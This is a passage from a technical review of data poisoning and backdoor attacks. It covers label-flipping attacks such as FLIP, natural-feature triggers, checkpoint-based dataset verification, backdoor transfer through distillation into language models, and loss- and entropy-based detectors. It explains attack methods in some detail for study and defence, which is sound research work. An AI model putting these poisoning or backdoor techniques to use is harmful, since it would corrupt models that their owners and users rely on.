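When only 0.1% of the pictures were poisoned, these long, consistent gradients had little influence on the total gradient. Even if each of 50 poisoned pictures among 50,000 had a gradient ten times as long as a clean picture's, the poisoned pictures would contribute only about 1% of the combined length of all the gradients.

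Poisoned gradients do not always point in similar directions, however. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied a clean-label attack without a trigger, which slightly distorts training pictures so that the network misclassifies one chosen test picture. For a network trained from scratch, the smallest group they found that was enough for the attack to succeed contained about 8% of the 500 poisoned pictures. After a few epochs, the gradients of these effective pictures pointed in directions unlike each other's and unlike those of other pictures in their class. The effective pictures didn't have the highest loss, so discarding high-loss examples removed many clean pictures and failed to eliminate the effective ones. A test for tight clusters of gradients would miss this attack, but replacing it with a test for isolated gradients could miss a strong trigger.

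### Why triggered examples are often fitted early

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and recorded the average loss on poisoned and clean pictures separately. In all nine cases, the loss fell faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones. For six attacks, the loss on poisoned pictures was almost zero after two epochs. It fell more slowly for the other three: one that adds a faint wave pattern to correctly labelled pictures, and two that target the network's internal features. In general, the loss fell faster for attacks with higher success rates. For a simple patch attack, it also fell faster when more of the data was poisoned.

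The number of examples that share a pattern helps explain the order in which a network learns. Suppose that 900 clean pictures fall into 30 visually distinct kinds of 30 pictures, each kind with its own feature, and that 100 poisoned pictures share one trigger. If all these patterns have the same length, the first push on the trigger is $100 \times 0.5 = 50$, while the push on each kind's feature is at most $30 \times 0.5 = 15$. The private pattern of a stray mislabelled picture gets only 0.5. The network therefore fits the triggered pictures first, the ordinary clean pictures next, and stray wrong labels last, though the order can differ when the true rule is hard to find, as in modular arithmetic. If all 900 clean pictures shared a single signal, as in the simplest linear model, the network would fit them before the triggered ones. Li and colleagues make the related point that any real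 dataset includes some hard pictures that keep the average clean loss up.

Low loss alone is an unreliable sign of poison. Li and colleagues examined the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with a patch attack. The network had also fitted many clean pictures by then, so only 26% of the pictures they examined were poisoned, compared with 10% in a random selection. On traffic signs, 89% of the lowest-loss pictures were poisoned.

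Their method, also called Anti-Backdoor Learning, widens the gap by changing the loss. Whenever an example's loss drops below a threshold $\gamma$, training pushes it back up:

$$\text{modified loss} = \operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

This keeps the loss on clean pictures from settling near zero, while the loss on poisoned pictures falls too fast for the threshold to stop it. With the change, the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss were all poisoned. The network then trains normally for a while and finally increases its loss on these isolated pictures, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 98% to 8%, and clean accuracy did not fall on average. The method was weakest against an attack that combines features of ordinary pictures, which still succeeded 30% of the time.

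*BackdoorBench* confirmed the early fitting in most cases, but when the trigger was a small patch, the loss on poisoned pictures fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones. The finished backdoor still worked well. The researchers suspect that the random changes their program makes to training pictures interfere with such a small patch, as cropping and flipping did with Turner and colleagues' corner trigger. Li and colleagues made no such changes when they recorded their loss curves, which could explain why their curves for the same type of attack looked so different.

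Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, which distorts the poisoned pictures, is another exception. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 pictures that Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated were poisoned. At 5%, none were, although a random selection would have included about 25. A likely reason is that the loss on the distorted pictures stays high until the network learns the trigger, which takes longer when fewer pictures are poisoned. Unusually early fitting is therefore evidence of a strong, common pattern in the data, but a run without early fitting may still be poisoned.

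### When accuracy stays the same

Poisoning may not change a network's accuracy, the measure its owner normally watches. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) showed this in *MetaPoison* with many repeated runs. Their attack slightly alters pictures of dogs so that a network trained on them will classify one particular photograph of a bird as a dog. Every label stays correct and there is no trigger, so the attack is neither label poisoning nor a backdoor. The attacker simulates two steps of training on the altered pictures, checks how the steps affect the network's classification of the bird, and adjusts the pictures accordingly. The attacker repeats this on 24 networks at different stages of training so that the pictures will also work on a network whose random seed is unknown.

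The researchers trained 72 networks with different seeds at each of three levels of poison. They tracked accuracy on held-out pictures and the *attacker's loss*, which is negative when the network classifies the bird as a dog.

| Share of training set poisoned | Accuracy on held-out pictures | Attacker's loss late in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 80% | about +12 |
| 0.5% | about 80% | around 0 |
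| 5% | about 80% | about −6 |

The three groups' accuracy curves overlapped throughout training, as did their training accuracy curves. The attacker's loss started at about the same level in all three groups and then diverged. It varied much more from run to run than accuracy did because it depends on a single picture. Still, it ended above zero in all the clean networks and below zero in nearly all of those with 5% poison.

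A single comparison can mislead. In the 0.5% group, some networks classified the bird correctly and others did not, although only the seed differed. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained 300 networks on the same 500 altered dog images, 1% of the training set, and the attack succeeded in about half of them. An investigator who retrained once on this data might get a network that behaves normally, even on the bird.

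The investigator would also have to know which bird picture the attacker chose to measure the attacker's loss, just as they would have to know the trigger to measure an attack success rate. The poison did visibly affect ordinary accuracy at a share of 10%, but attackers seldom need that much.

### Checking a declared dataset

A regulator or customer may want to know whether a developer really trained a model on the data it declared. Choi and colleagues propose checks for a verifier who receives the declared data, the training code and a series of *checkpoints*, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals. The verifier can start from one checkpoint, $W_{i-1}$, train on the data declared for the next segment, and compare the result $\hat{W}_i$ with the developer's own checkpoint $W_i$. The measure is the parameter distance divided by the average length of the two moves:

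$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac12\big(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\big)}.$$

If the two moves have equal length and the angle between them is $\vartheta$, this equals $2\sin(\vartheta/2)$, which is about 0.17 for an angle of 10° and 1.41 for a right angle. The usual objection to parameter distance does not apply because both runs start from the same parameters and use the same data in the same order. Small differences remain because hardware does not repeat a long calculation exactly. The verifier retrains the segment several times to measure how large these differences normally are.

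Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They secretly added data to a single segment, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from a collection of computer code. Retraining revealed both additions. For a model with 70 million parameters, it also revealed an addition of about 3% (1/32) from the same source. Smaller additions than those tested may also be detectable.

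Retraining every segment would take as much compute as the original run, so the verifier has to choose which ones to retrain. Extra data moves the parameters farther than usual, which causes a spike in the distances between successive checkpoints. If a developer spreads the extra data over the whole run, no segment stands out, but a few randomly chosen segments will probably contain some of it.

Missing data is easier to check because the verifier has the texts that the developer claims to have used. A language model's loss on a text drops most in the segment where it trains on that text. Choi and colleagues measure how much further the loss fell on each declared text than on texts kept out of training. They then find the value that a tenth of the held-out texts fall below. A text that the developer skipped has the same 10% chance of falling below this value as a held-out text, whereas a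 text the model trained on rarely does. If 2% of a segment's declared texts fall below it, the developer skipped at most about $2/10 = 20\%$ of them. For GPT-2, a sample of 1% of the texts was enough to distinguish complete segments from those with 5%, 50% or 95% of the data missing. The estimate was less useful for the smaller model.

The checks are much weaker against a small amount of poison. Each GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the 5% addition was about 25 million tokens. Souly and colleagues created a backdoor with 250 documents containing about 420,000 tokens. That is less than 0.1% of one segment, or about 0.005% of each segment if an attacker spread the documents over all 18. Halder and colleagues' theorem suggests that the shift in the parameters shrinks in proportion to the share of poison. The random variation between honest retrainings does not shrink with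 it, and a backdoor can keep working at a tiny share. Choi and colleagues state that their method cannot yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors.

Secretly replacing a correct label with a wrong one removes one example and adds another, so the amount of data stays the same. Choi and colleagues warn that combining removals with additions can hide the spike in the distances between checkpoints. The verifier could still retrain the segment or look for declared examples that the model seems not to have learned, but Choi and colleagues ran experiments only on text without class labels.

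A verifier must also prevent the developer from inventing a second dataset to fit the same checkpoints. Choi and colleagues do this by calculating the random seed from a cryptographic hash of the dataset. If the developer altered even one example in the declaration, the seed would change, and so would the starting parameters and the order of the data. But this checks only whether the declared dataset matches the run. If a crowd worker planted wrong labels before the developer declared the dataset, an honest developer would declare them with the rest of the data, and retraining would reproduce every checkpoint.

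### What a departure proves

If retraining gives parameters that differ from a checkpoint by more than honest reruns differ from each other, the declared data and settings did not produce that checkpoint. Once the verifier has ruled out differences in the settings, such as an undeclared learning rate, the remaining explanation is that the data differed from what was declared. Undeclared data does not prove a backdoor. The additions that Choi and colleagues detected were ordinary web text and code with no trigger, and they moved the parameters far more than a few hundred poisoned documents probably would.

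The same caution applies to gradients and loss, because large gradients can come from accidental wrong labels, and very early fitting can come from a harmless pattern that many pictures of one class share, such as a photographer's watermark. To show that a network has a backdoor, an investigator has to find a trigger that changes its answers on many inputs and rule out an ordinary feature as the explanation. An attacker who already has a backdoored network can also use its training trajectory to choose wrong labels that lead a new network along a similar path.

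## Backdoors made by changing labels alone

In a label-only attack, the network never trains on the trigger, but it can still learn to respond to the trigger because some ordinary pictures resemble triggered ones. When an attacker mislabels such a picture, training on it changes the parameters partly as training on a mislabeled triggered picture would, and many of these changes can add up to a backdoor.

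We can use the linear classifier to estimate how closely the relabelled inputs must resemble the trigger. Changing an input's label from $-1$ to $+1$ adds $x$ to the push on the weights. Let $v$ be a unit vector in the trigger's direction, and suppose that ordinary inputs vary along $v$ with a spread of one. Their components along $v$ roughly cancel if the attacker flips labels at random. But if the attacker flips the labels of the 10% of class $-1$ inputs with the largest components, those components average about 1.75, and the push on $v$ is about the same as in a relabelling attack with a trigger of strength 1.75. With two equal classes, the flips make up 5% of the training set, as in the worked example of Flynn and colleagues' model. For a test trigger of strength 4.5, the equations in that example give an average score of about $+0.04$ in favour of the attacker's class. The attack therefore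 works slightly more than half the time, because the strong trigger at test time makes up for the weak resemblance in training.

In a deep network, changing a picture's label adds derivatives of the network's scores to the gradient, not the picture itself. Two pictures with little in common pixel by pixel can have similar derivatives, so an attacker who looks only for the trigger's pattern in the pictures may relabel the wrong ones.

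### Imitating a backdoored run

Jha and colleagues call their attack FLIP. Ideally, the attacker would choose the labels $\tilde{y}$ directly for their effect on the trained network $\theta_{\tilde{y}}$:

$$\max_{\tilde{y}}\ \ \text{attack success rate}(\theta_{\tilde{y}}) + \lambda \cdot \text{clean accuracy}(\theta_{\tilde{y}}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of clean accuracy. This is impractical, because every improvement to the labels would require differentiating through a whole training run.

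FLIP replaces this problem with *trajectory matching*. The attacker trains an "expert" network with an ordinary relabelling attack and saves its parameters along the way. From a saved point $\theta_k$, one gradient step on a batch that includes triggered pictures leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. Another step from $\theta_k$ uses the same pictures without the trigger and with adjustable labels, and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker looks for labels that make the two steps agree, as measured by

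$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{param}} = \frac{\|\theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|^2}.$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two end points, and the denominator is the squared length of the expert's step. In plain gradient descent, each step is a gradient scaled by the same learning rate, so the ratio equals $\|g_p - g_u\|^2 / \|g_p\|^2$, where $g_p$ is the gradient from the batch with triggered pictures and $g_u$ is the gradient from clean pictures with the attacker's labels. The ratio is 0 if the steps are identical, 1 if the labels produce no movement, and 2 if the steps are equally long but perpendicular. Gradients are much longer early in training, so without the denominator those steps would dominate the search.

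If the ratio were zero at every step, training on clean pictures would reproduce the backdoored network exactly. The attacker normally can't achieve a perfect match, because a batch of 250 pictures in ten classes provides only 2,250 numbers to adjust, while the smallest network in these experiments has about half a million parameters. Jha and colleagues expect an imperfect match to weaken the backdoor gradually, as long as training is not too chaotic.

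The search produces *soft labels*, which divide the probability among several classes. An annotator has to name one class, so the attacker changes only the labels for which the probability of a wrong class most exceeds that of the true one. Changing more labels strengthens the backdoor but lowers clean accuracy.

### How well the flips work

Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on CIFAR-10 by trying to make a 32-layer network classify images of trucks that contained a trigger as deer. They used three triggers: a faint pattern of waves, small black-and-white patches in the four corners, and three recoloured pixels. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the attack success rate on trucks, averaged over ten networks.

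| Labels changed | Waves | Corner patches | Three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% / 0.1% | 92.5% / 0.0% | 92.6% / 0.0% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 92.3% / 12.4% | 92.4% / 28.4% | 92.2% / 3.3% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.1% / 54.9% | 92.0% / 95.3% | 91.7% / 6.0% |
| 500 (1%) | 91.7% / 87.2% | 91.6% / 99.6% | 91.2% / 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% / 99.4% | 90.8% / 99.5% | 90.0% / 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% / 99.8% | 89.9% / 99.9% | 88.9% / 29.9% |

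A reproduction in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* also reached 99.7% with 3% of the labels changed. When the attacker wanted the wave trigger to work on every class except deer, 1,000 label flips gave a success rate of 88.9% and 1,500 gave 95.6%.

A success rate measured only on trucks can be high without a backdoor. If an attacker labels many trucks "deer", the network will call many trucks deer whether or not they contain the trigger. Clean accuracy gives a rough check. Trucks make up a tenth of the test pictures, so if they account for the whole fall in accuracy, each lost percentage point means the network gets another 10% of ordinary trucks wrong. The last column of the next table applies this to 1,000 flips. Jha and colleagues compared FLIP with two simpler rules. One picks trucks at random, and the other picks the pictures most similar to the trigger pixel by pixel,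 as measured by their inner product with it.

| Rule for choosing the labels | Trigger | Success on triggered trucks | Implied errors on ordinary trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Waves | 16.2% | 14% |
| Largest inner product | Waves | 17.9% | 17% |
| FLIP | Waves | 99.4% | 17% |
| FLIP | Corner patches | 99.5% | 17% |
| FLIP | Three pixels | 21.2% | 26% |

With random flips, the trigger seems to add almost nothing to the attack's success. Relabelling all 5,000 trucks raises the success rate to 94.9%, but clean accuracy drops to 83.0% because the network no longer learns to recognise trucks. FLIP's labels reduce accuracy about as much as 1,000 random ones, yet they make the network misclassify nearly every truck image with waves or corner patches. The estimate also agrees with a direct measurement. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger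 Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later tested FLIP and found that clean accuracy fell by 1.7% on average but by 13.3% for the attacked class.

For the three-pixel trigger, FLIP probably created no backdoor. Its success rate is below the implied error rate on ordinary trucks at both 1,000 flips and 1,500 flips (29.9% against about 37% at 1,500). Jha and colleagues note that this trigger changes the pictures least. A likely explanation is that hardly any ordinary picture affects the network as those three pixels do, so the attacker has almost nothing suitable to mislabel.

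The inner-product rule's failure is more surprising, because the linear model predicts that the rule will work well. Another experiment by Jha and colleagues suggests why it doesn't. When they matched the gradients of an expert with random weights, 1,000 flips gave a success rate of 12.1%. With an expert trained for one epoch, the rate was 85.0%, and with five epochs, 98.0%. The useful resemblance between a picture and the trigger therefore seems to lie in features that the network has begun to learn, and comparing raw pixels misses it.

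### What the attacker has to know

The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's starting parameters or the order of the training examples. Labels from a single expert run worked 98.0% of the time with 1,000 flips. Knowing the pictures matters more. The attack worked 85.5% of the time when the attacker could see 60% of them, and 62.5% of the time when the attacker could see 40%. At 20%, it worked 15.7% of the time, which ordinary confusion between trucks and deer could explain.

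The labels also worked on networks the attacker had not designed them for. With 1,500 flips designed on the 32-layer network, the wave trigger succeeded 98.0% of the time on an 18-layer network of the same family. Labels designed on the 18-layer network did worse, at 82.4%. The transferred labels reached 63.0% on VGG-19, an older and much larger design, and 40.2% on a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet and needed only a new final layer. Jha and colleagues conclude that the labels exploit a relationship between the pictures and the trigger, and depend only weakly on the victim's network.

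Xu and colleagues found FLIP less effective. With 3% of the labels changed and a trigger meant to work on all classes, it succeeded only when the victim's network was similar to the expert. On a vision transformer, its success rate was 3.4%. The two groups attacked different sets of classes, so their figures are not directly comparable, but both report that FLIP transfers within a family of networks and weakens on a transformer. FLIP also does worse on larger tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, its success rate levelled off at about 57% in Jha and colleagues' own tests.

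### When the gradient changes direction

Jha and colleagues also measured how closely the gradient from clean pictures with the attacker's labels can match the gradient from a poisoned batch. They compared three gradients: $g_p$ from the expert's poisoned batch, $g_u$ from the clean version of that batch with the attacker's labels, and $g_c$ from the clean version with the true labels. At first, $g_u$ pointed in nearly the same direction as $g_c$. After about 200 batches, it abruptly turned towards $g_p$.

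The change after 200 steps seems to occur in the attacker's search for labels. They introduce the analysis as one of "training on label-corrupted data", which could suggest instead that a victim's network trains normally for 200 steps and then starts to acquire the backdoor. But the change coincides with a drop in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{param}}$, which only the attacker minimises. The search also draws its starting points at random from the expert's saved parameters, so its 200th batch does not correspond to the 200th step of anyone's training.

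The starting labels explain the first phase. The search begins close to the true labels, so $g_u$ has to resemble $g_c$ at first. One pass through the data took 225 batches in this experiment, so most pictures still had their starting labels when they first appeared in a batch. The turn could hardly have happened much earlier, so we may learn little about neural networks from its timing.

The result shows the attack's premise, that relabelled clean pictures can produce a gradient close to the poisoned one at parameters a backdoored network passes through, but not that a victim's parameters follow the expert's. The victim trains on rounded labels, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that its parameters drift away from the expert's. The evidence that the backdoor survives both the rounding and the drift is the attack's success rate on the finished networks.

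### Triggers that the pictures already contain

FLIP starts with a trigger and searches for labels, but an attacker can also search the pictures for a naturally occurring feature that could serve as a trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (Rong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of labelling every picture taken on a cloudy day with the attacker's class. Cloudy weather then predicts that class perfectly in the training set, and the network may learn to rely on it.

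The backdoor works best when the attacker mislabels every picture with the feature, because each one that keeps its true label weakens the link between the feature and the wrong label. The feature also has to be simple enough for the network to learn before it fits the wrong labels some other way. If the attacker wants to use the backdoor at will, the feature must be easy to add to a new picture.

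Such triggers lower the network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures. These contain the feature about as often as training pictures do, and the network will misclassify many of the ones that have it. Suppose that 5% of pictures have the feature and that the backdoor works on 90% of those outside the attacker's class. With ten classes, the network then wrongly gives the attacker's label to about $0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 4\%$ of ordinary test pictures. An artificial trigger that never occurs naturally avoids this loss, though FLIP loses accuracy for other reasons.

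In *Clean-image Backdoor*, Chen and colleagues (2023) used combinations of objects as triggers to attack multi-label models, which list everything in a picture. A trigger might be a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light in the same scene, and the attacker falsifies the labels of all training pictures with that combination. They report that the attack succeeded 98% of the time and the model still worked on normal inputs. When Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on two sets of photographs with 5% of the labels poisoned, it succeeded 85–88% of the time, but the rate varied widely between combinations. Mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for such models, was 73–75% for the classes under attack, compared with 93–94% under Xu and colleagues' own attack. Rong and colleagues object that this is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because the attacker cannot add the trigger to an arbitrary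 picture and has to wait for a suitable scene.

Rong and colleagues' own trigger is a weighted sum of the pixels in one corner. The attacker relabels the training pictures with the highest sums and, at test time, slightly changes the corner of a new picture to raise its sum. With 5% of CIFAR-10's labels changed, a 20-layer network gave the attacker's label to 89.9% of test pictures that already had a high sum, but to only 48.2% of pictures the attacker had altered. With 2% changed, most altered pictures did not get the attacker's label. Rong and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy between these rates as slight, although the calculation above suggests a loss of several points compared with a clean run.

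Xu and colleagues reduced both costs by searching for the feature automatically. They train an image generator to make two versions of each picture, under three requirements:

- both versions must look like real pictures from the dataset;
- a second network must be able to tell the versions apart easily;
- the difference between them should have as little as possible to do with the picture's class.

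The search mostly found colour features and, for handwritten digits, stroke thickness. The attacker relabels the training pictures that most resemble the second version and uses the generator to give a test picture the same feature. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with 0.5% of the pictures outside the target class relabelled, and 98.5% of the time with 0.1% (45 pictures). Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With 100 classes, the success rates were 92.1% and 45.9%. Xu and colleagues also tried a hand-picked feature, relabelling the darkest 1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. This succeeded only 42.9% of the time, so a natural feature doesn't automatically make a good trigger.

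A simple bound separates the two things that can go wrong in such an attack. Let $\delta$ be the share of naturally occurring pictures with the feature to which the network fails to give the attacker's label. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between these pictures and the ones that the attacker generates, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two groups assign to any set of pictures. Then

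$$\text{attack success rate} \ge 1 - \delta - \varepsilon.$$

The network gives the attacker's label to a share $1-\delta$ of the natural pictures, and switching to generated pictures can lower that share by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\delta$ is 2% and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the attack succeeds at least 93% of the time. The bound holds for any network, but $\varepsilon$ is hard to measure for images, so the evidence that the attack works comes mostly from the experiments. These used the true class of each test picture to generate the trigger, which an attacker might have to estimate.

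Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, extended the idea to ImageNet. They looked for a pattern that many pictures nearly share, either in a small corner patch or in the low frequencies, which carry a picture's broad layout of light and colour. They then relabelled the pictures closest to the pattern and, in test pictures, replaced the corner patch or low frequencies with the pattern. With 1% of the labels changed, the low-frequency trigger succeeded 99.7% of the time with no measurable loss of accuracy. The corner patch succeeded 70.2% of the time with 1% of the labels changed and 99.2% with 3%, with a loss of about one percentage point in accuracy.

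| Attack | Source of the trigger | Labels changed | Success | Cost on normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Attacker's choice (corner patches) | 1% | 99.6%, trucks only | 0.9 points |
| Chen and colleagues, as retested | Combination of objects | 5% | 85–88% | Large for the classes under attack |
| Rong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Weighted sum of corner pixels | 5% | 48% if added, 90% if natural | "Slight", probably several points |
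| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Feature found by a generator | 0.5% | 100% | Under 1 point |
| Lee and colleagues, ImageNet | Common low-frequency pattern | 1% | 99.7% | None measurable |

In the most efficient attacks, the data determines the trigger. FLIP is the only attack in the table that starts from a trigger the attacker chooses, and it fails with a three-pixel trigger, so not every choice works.

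### Soft labels from a teacher

Labels can also come from another network. In *knowledge distillation*, a "student" network learns to match the output probabilities, or "soft labels", of a "teacher", usually to get similar accuracy from a smaller model. If someone has backdoored the teacher, the student might acquire the backdoor through the soft labels, even if all its training pictures are clean.

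An ordinary backdoor hardly ever passes from a teacher network to a student that learns from the teacher's outputs on clean pictures. Jha and colleagues trained a teacher on pictures with the wave trigger, and the trigger then worked 99.9% of the time. The student classified 94.4% of clean pictures correctly, and the trigger worked on it 0.2% of the time.

A linear teacher, by contrast, scores every input as $w \cdot x$, so a student that matches its scores on inputs that vary in all directions recovers all of $w$, including the weight on the trigger. A deep network can detect the trigger with neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, as some did in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network. Those neurons don't affect the soft labels for clean pictures. Lee and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. They identified the channels that contributed most to the attacker's class in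 backdoored ImageNet networks and checked how much the same channels contributed on clean pictures. For four attacks with artificial triggers, the channels ranked in roughly the lowest fifth. For the attack with naturally common patterns, they ranked much higher, in most cases near the middle or above.

Jha and colleagues backdoored the student with softFLIP, a version of FLIP that skips the rounding step and gives the student the soft labels directly. To limit the damage to accuracy, they blended each soft label with the true label. On an 18-layer student, the wave trigger succeeded 98.7% of the time with no weight on the true label, 86.1% with a weight of 0.8, and 33.6% with a weight of 0.9. Clean accuracy at a weight of 0.8 was 93.7%. On the same network, FLIP's hard labels reached a success rate of 81.2% with 1,000 flips, at a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Changing many labels slightly can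 therefore make the trigger succeed more often than changing a few labels completely, with less loss of clean accuracy.

SoftFLIP assumes that the attacker can return any probabilities for the student's training pictures. That fits a dishonest labelling service better than a teacher network that the victim downloads, because a downloaded network's outputs have to come from its own weights. Lee and colleagues designed backdoors that do pass from such a teacher to its student. In their ImageNet experiments, these backdoors worked 95–99% of the time in the students, whereas four standard backdoors worked at least 96% of the time in the teachers but less than 1% of the time in the students. The new backdoors pass to the student because clean pictures often come close to the pattern, which shifts the teacher's probabilities towards the attacker's class. When the distillation data included no pictures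 of that class, their success rate in the students fell to zero.

### Distilled language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, so each token in its training text serves as a label. A student can learn from text the teacher wrote, which gives it one hard label at each position. It can also learn from soft labels by matching the teacher's *logits*, the scores that determine the probability of every possible next token. In the two studies below, the attacker controls the teacher's training, so the studies test how well distillation blocks a backdoor, not whether wrong labels can create one.

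De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six backdoored teacher models into students by matching logits on a public set of instructions. Each trigger was meant to make the model answer harmful requests. The triggers worked 10–93% of the time in the teachers but less than 6% of the time in the students. Their tokens appeared in only about 1% of the instructions. The researchers then built triggers from several words that are common individually but rarely occur together, and these worked in up to about 60% of tests on students. When the researchers removed every instruction containing a trigger word and then gradually put those instructions back, the student's backdoor grew stronger. Most of the effect came from instructions with just one of the words, which evidently shifted the teacher's probabilities slightly without setting off the backdoor.

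Some of those successes overstate the transfer, because distillation also made several students less safe in general. One student answered 63% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it. A second backdoor, which made the model answer in French, gives clearer evidence of transfer. With the same pair of models, 50% of answers were in French with the trigger and 2% without it.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of label, teachers' written text and their logits, using a backdoor that makes a model refuse ordinary requests. Students trained on the text refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for models with no distillation. Students trained to match the logits refused 20% on average, and up to 85.5% when the trigger consisted of common words.

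The difference makes sense if a trigger word raises the probability of a refusal only slightly. If the probability rises to 0.01%, 3,000 written answers, the number in Mansurov and colleagues' main dataset, will contain 0.3 refusals on average, so the student will probably be trained on none. A student trained to match logits instead learns from the raised probability every time.

Rare triggers also transferred in some of these experiments. After one student had matched the teacher's logits, an invented word and two random numbers each made it refuse 41–46% of triggered requests. De Muri and colleagues, however, found almost no transfer for rare triggers. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear because the two studies used different models and target behaviours, and Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once.

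## Finding planted labels

The owner of a suspect training set can look for wrong labels by checking the loss of each example, but two established rules for doing this conflict. Methods for label noise use the small-loss rule, which treats a high loss as a sign of a wrong label. Some backdoor defences, including Li and colleagues' Anti-Backdoor Learning, treat a loss that falls unusually early as a sign of poisoning.

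Suppose an annotator labels a cat "dog" by mistake. After a few epochs, the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.02 for this picture, so the loss is 3.9. The small-loss rule removes the picture, but a search for early-fitted examples misses it because the network hasn't fitted it yet. Now suppose an attacker puts a yellow square on many stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The network soon gives this label a probability of 0.99 for each, so the loss is 0.01. A search for early-fitted examples finds these pictures, but under the small-loss rule they look like some of the most reliable in the dataset.

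How well the early-fitting rule works also depends heavily on the attack. In *RPP*'s (2026) comparison, Anti-Backdoor Learning caught 86.4% of the poisoned examples in a patch attack like Gu and colleagues', but only 20.3% and 1.8% in two clean-label attacks, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus. Against Narcissus, it flagged a larger share of the clean examples (2.8%) than of the poisoned ones, so random selection would have worked slightly better. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues likewise describes clean-label poison as far harder to detect than relabelled poison.

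Anti-Backdoor Learning makes the network unlearn low-loss examples, which can do harm when the dataset is clean because those examples are good ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) ran the method on the original CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 83.4%.

Zhao and Wressnegger's method measures how uncertain the network is about each picture, using the entropy $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$ of its predicted probabilities. Entropy is near zero when the network is sure of its answer and about 2.3 when it considers ten classes equally likely. The method averages entropy over many epochs, with extra steps to widen the gap between clean and poisoned pictures, then trains a new network on the most uncertain pictures, about 55% of CIFAR-10. In tests of eight attacks with 5% of the training data poisoned, the attacks succeeded against the new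 network at most 5.7% of the time, and accuracy hardly changed. Entropy does not depend on the recorded label, and a network tends to stay unsure about an isolated mislabelled picture, so the method would probably keep many ordinary wrong labels.

### The same check on different features

Label-only attacks fit neither rule neatly, because the labels are wrong but no training picture contains the trigger. In October 2026, Arnab Dey and Mohammad Mahfuzul Islam published an audit of this case, *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. They used FLIP to change 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels. In their scenario, the dataset's owner has the pictures and the recorded labels but no trusted examples, and doesn't know which classes are under attack.

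Dey and Islam first checked that they could reproduce the attack on trucks, with "deer" as the attacker's label. With the wave trigger, the success rate and clean accuracy were both within half a point of Jha and colleagues' figures. With the patch trigger, clean accuracy matched at 89.9%, but the attack succeeded only 32.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original. Dey and Islam put a patch in one corner, whereas Jha and colleagues put one in all four, so this result does not refute the original. It is also little evidence of a working backdoor. Clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with correct labels, and if trucks account for the whole loss, the network gets about 26% of ordinary trucks wrong even without the trigger. Dey and Islam draw no conclusions about defences from the patch trigger and use the wave trigger for everything else.

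Their simplest detector, a neighbour check, describes each picture by a list of features and finds the 20 pictures with the most similar lists. The score of picture $i$ is the share of these neighbours $N(i)$ that have a different label:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \mathbf{1}[\tilde{y}_j \neq \tilde{y}_i].$$

A dog with the label "cat" scores 1 if all its neighbours have the label "dog". Dey and Islam ran the same check on the same labels with features from three sources:

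- the last hidden layer of a network trained on the poisoned labels;
- the same layer of an identical network trained on the correct labels;
- DINOv2, a public image encoder that learned from web pictures without labels and stays frozen during the audit.

They measured the results by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When the attack targeted dogs and the attacker's label was "cat", the neighbour check scored 0.546 on the poisoned network's features, 0.995 on the clean-label network's and 0.967 on the frozen encoder's.

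Comparison with the clean-label network rules out one possible explanation for the low score, that features from any network trained with labels are unsuitable for finding label errors. The two networks have the same architecture and training recipe and trained on the same pictures. Only the labels differ, so fitting the flipped labels must have changed the features.

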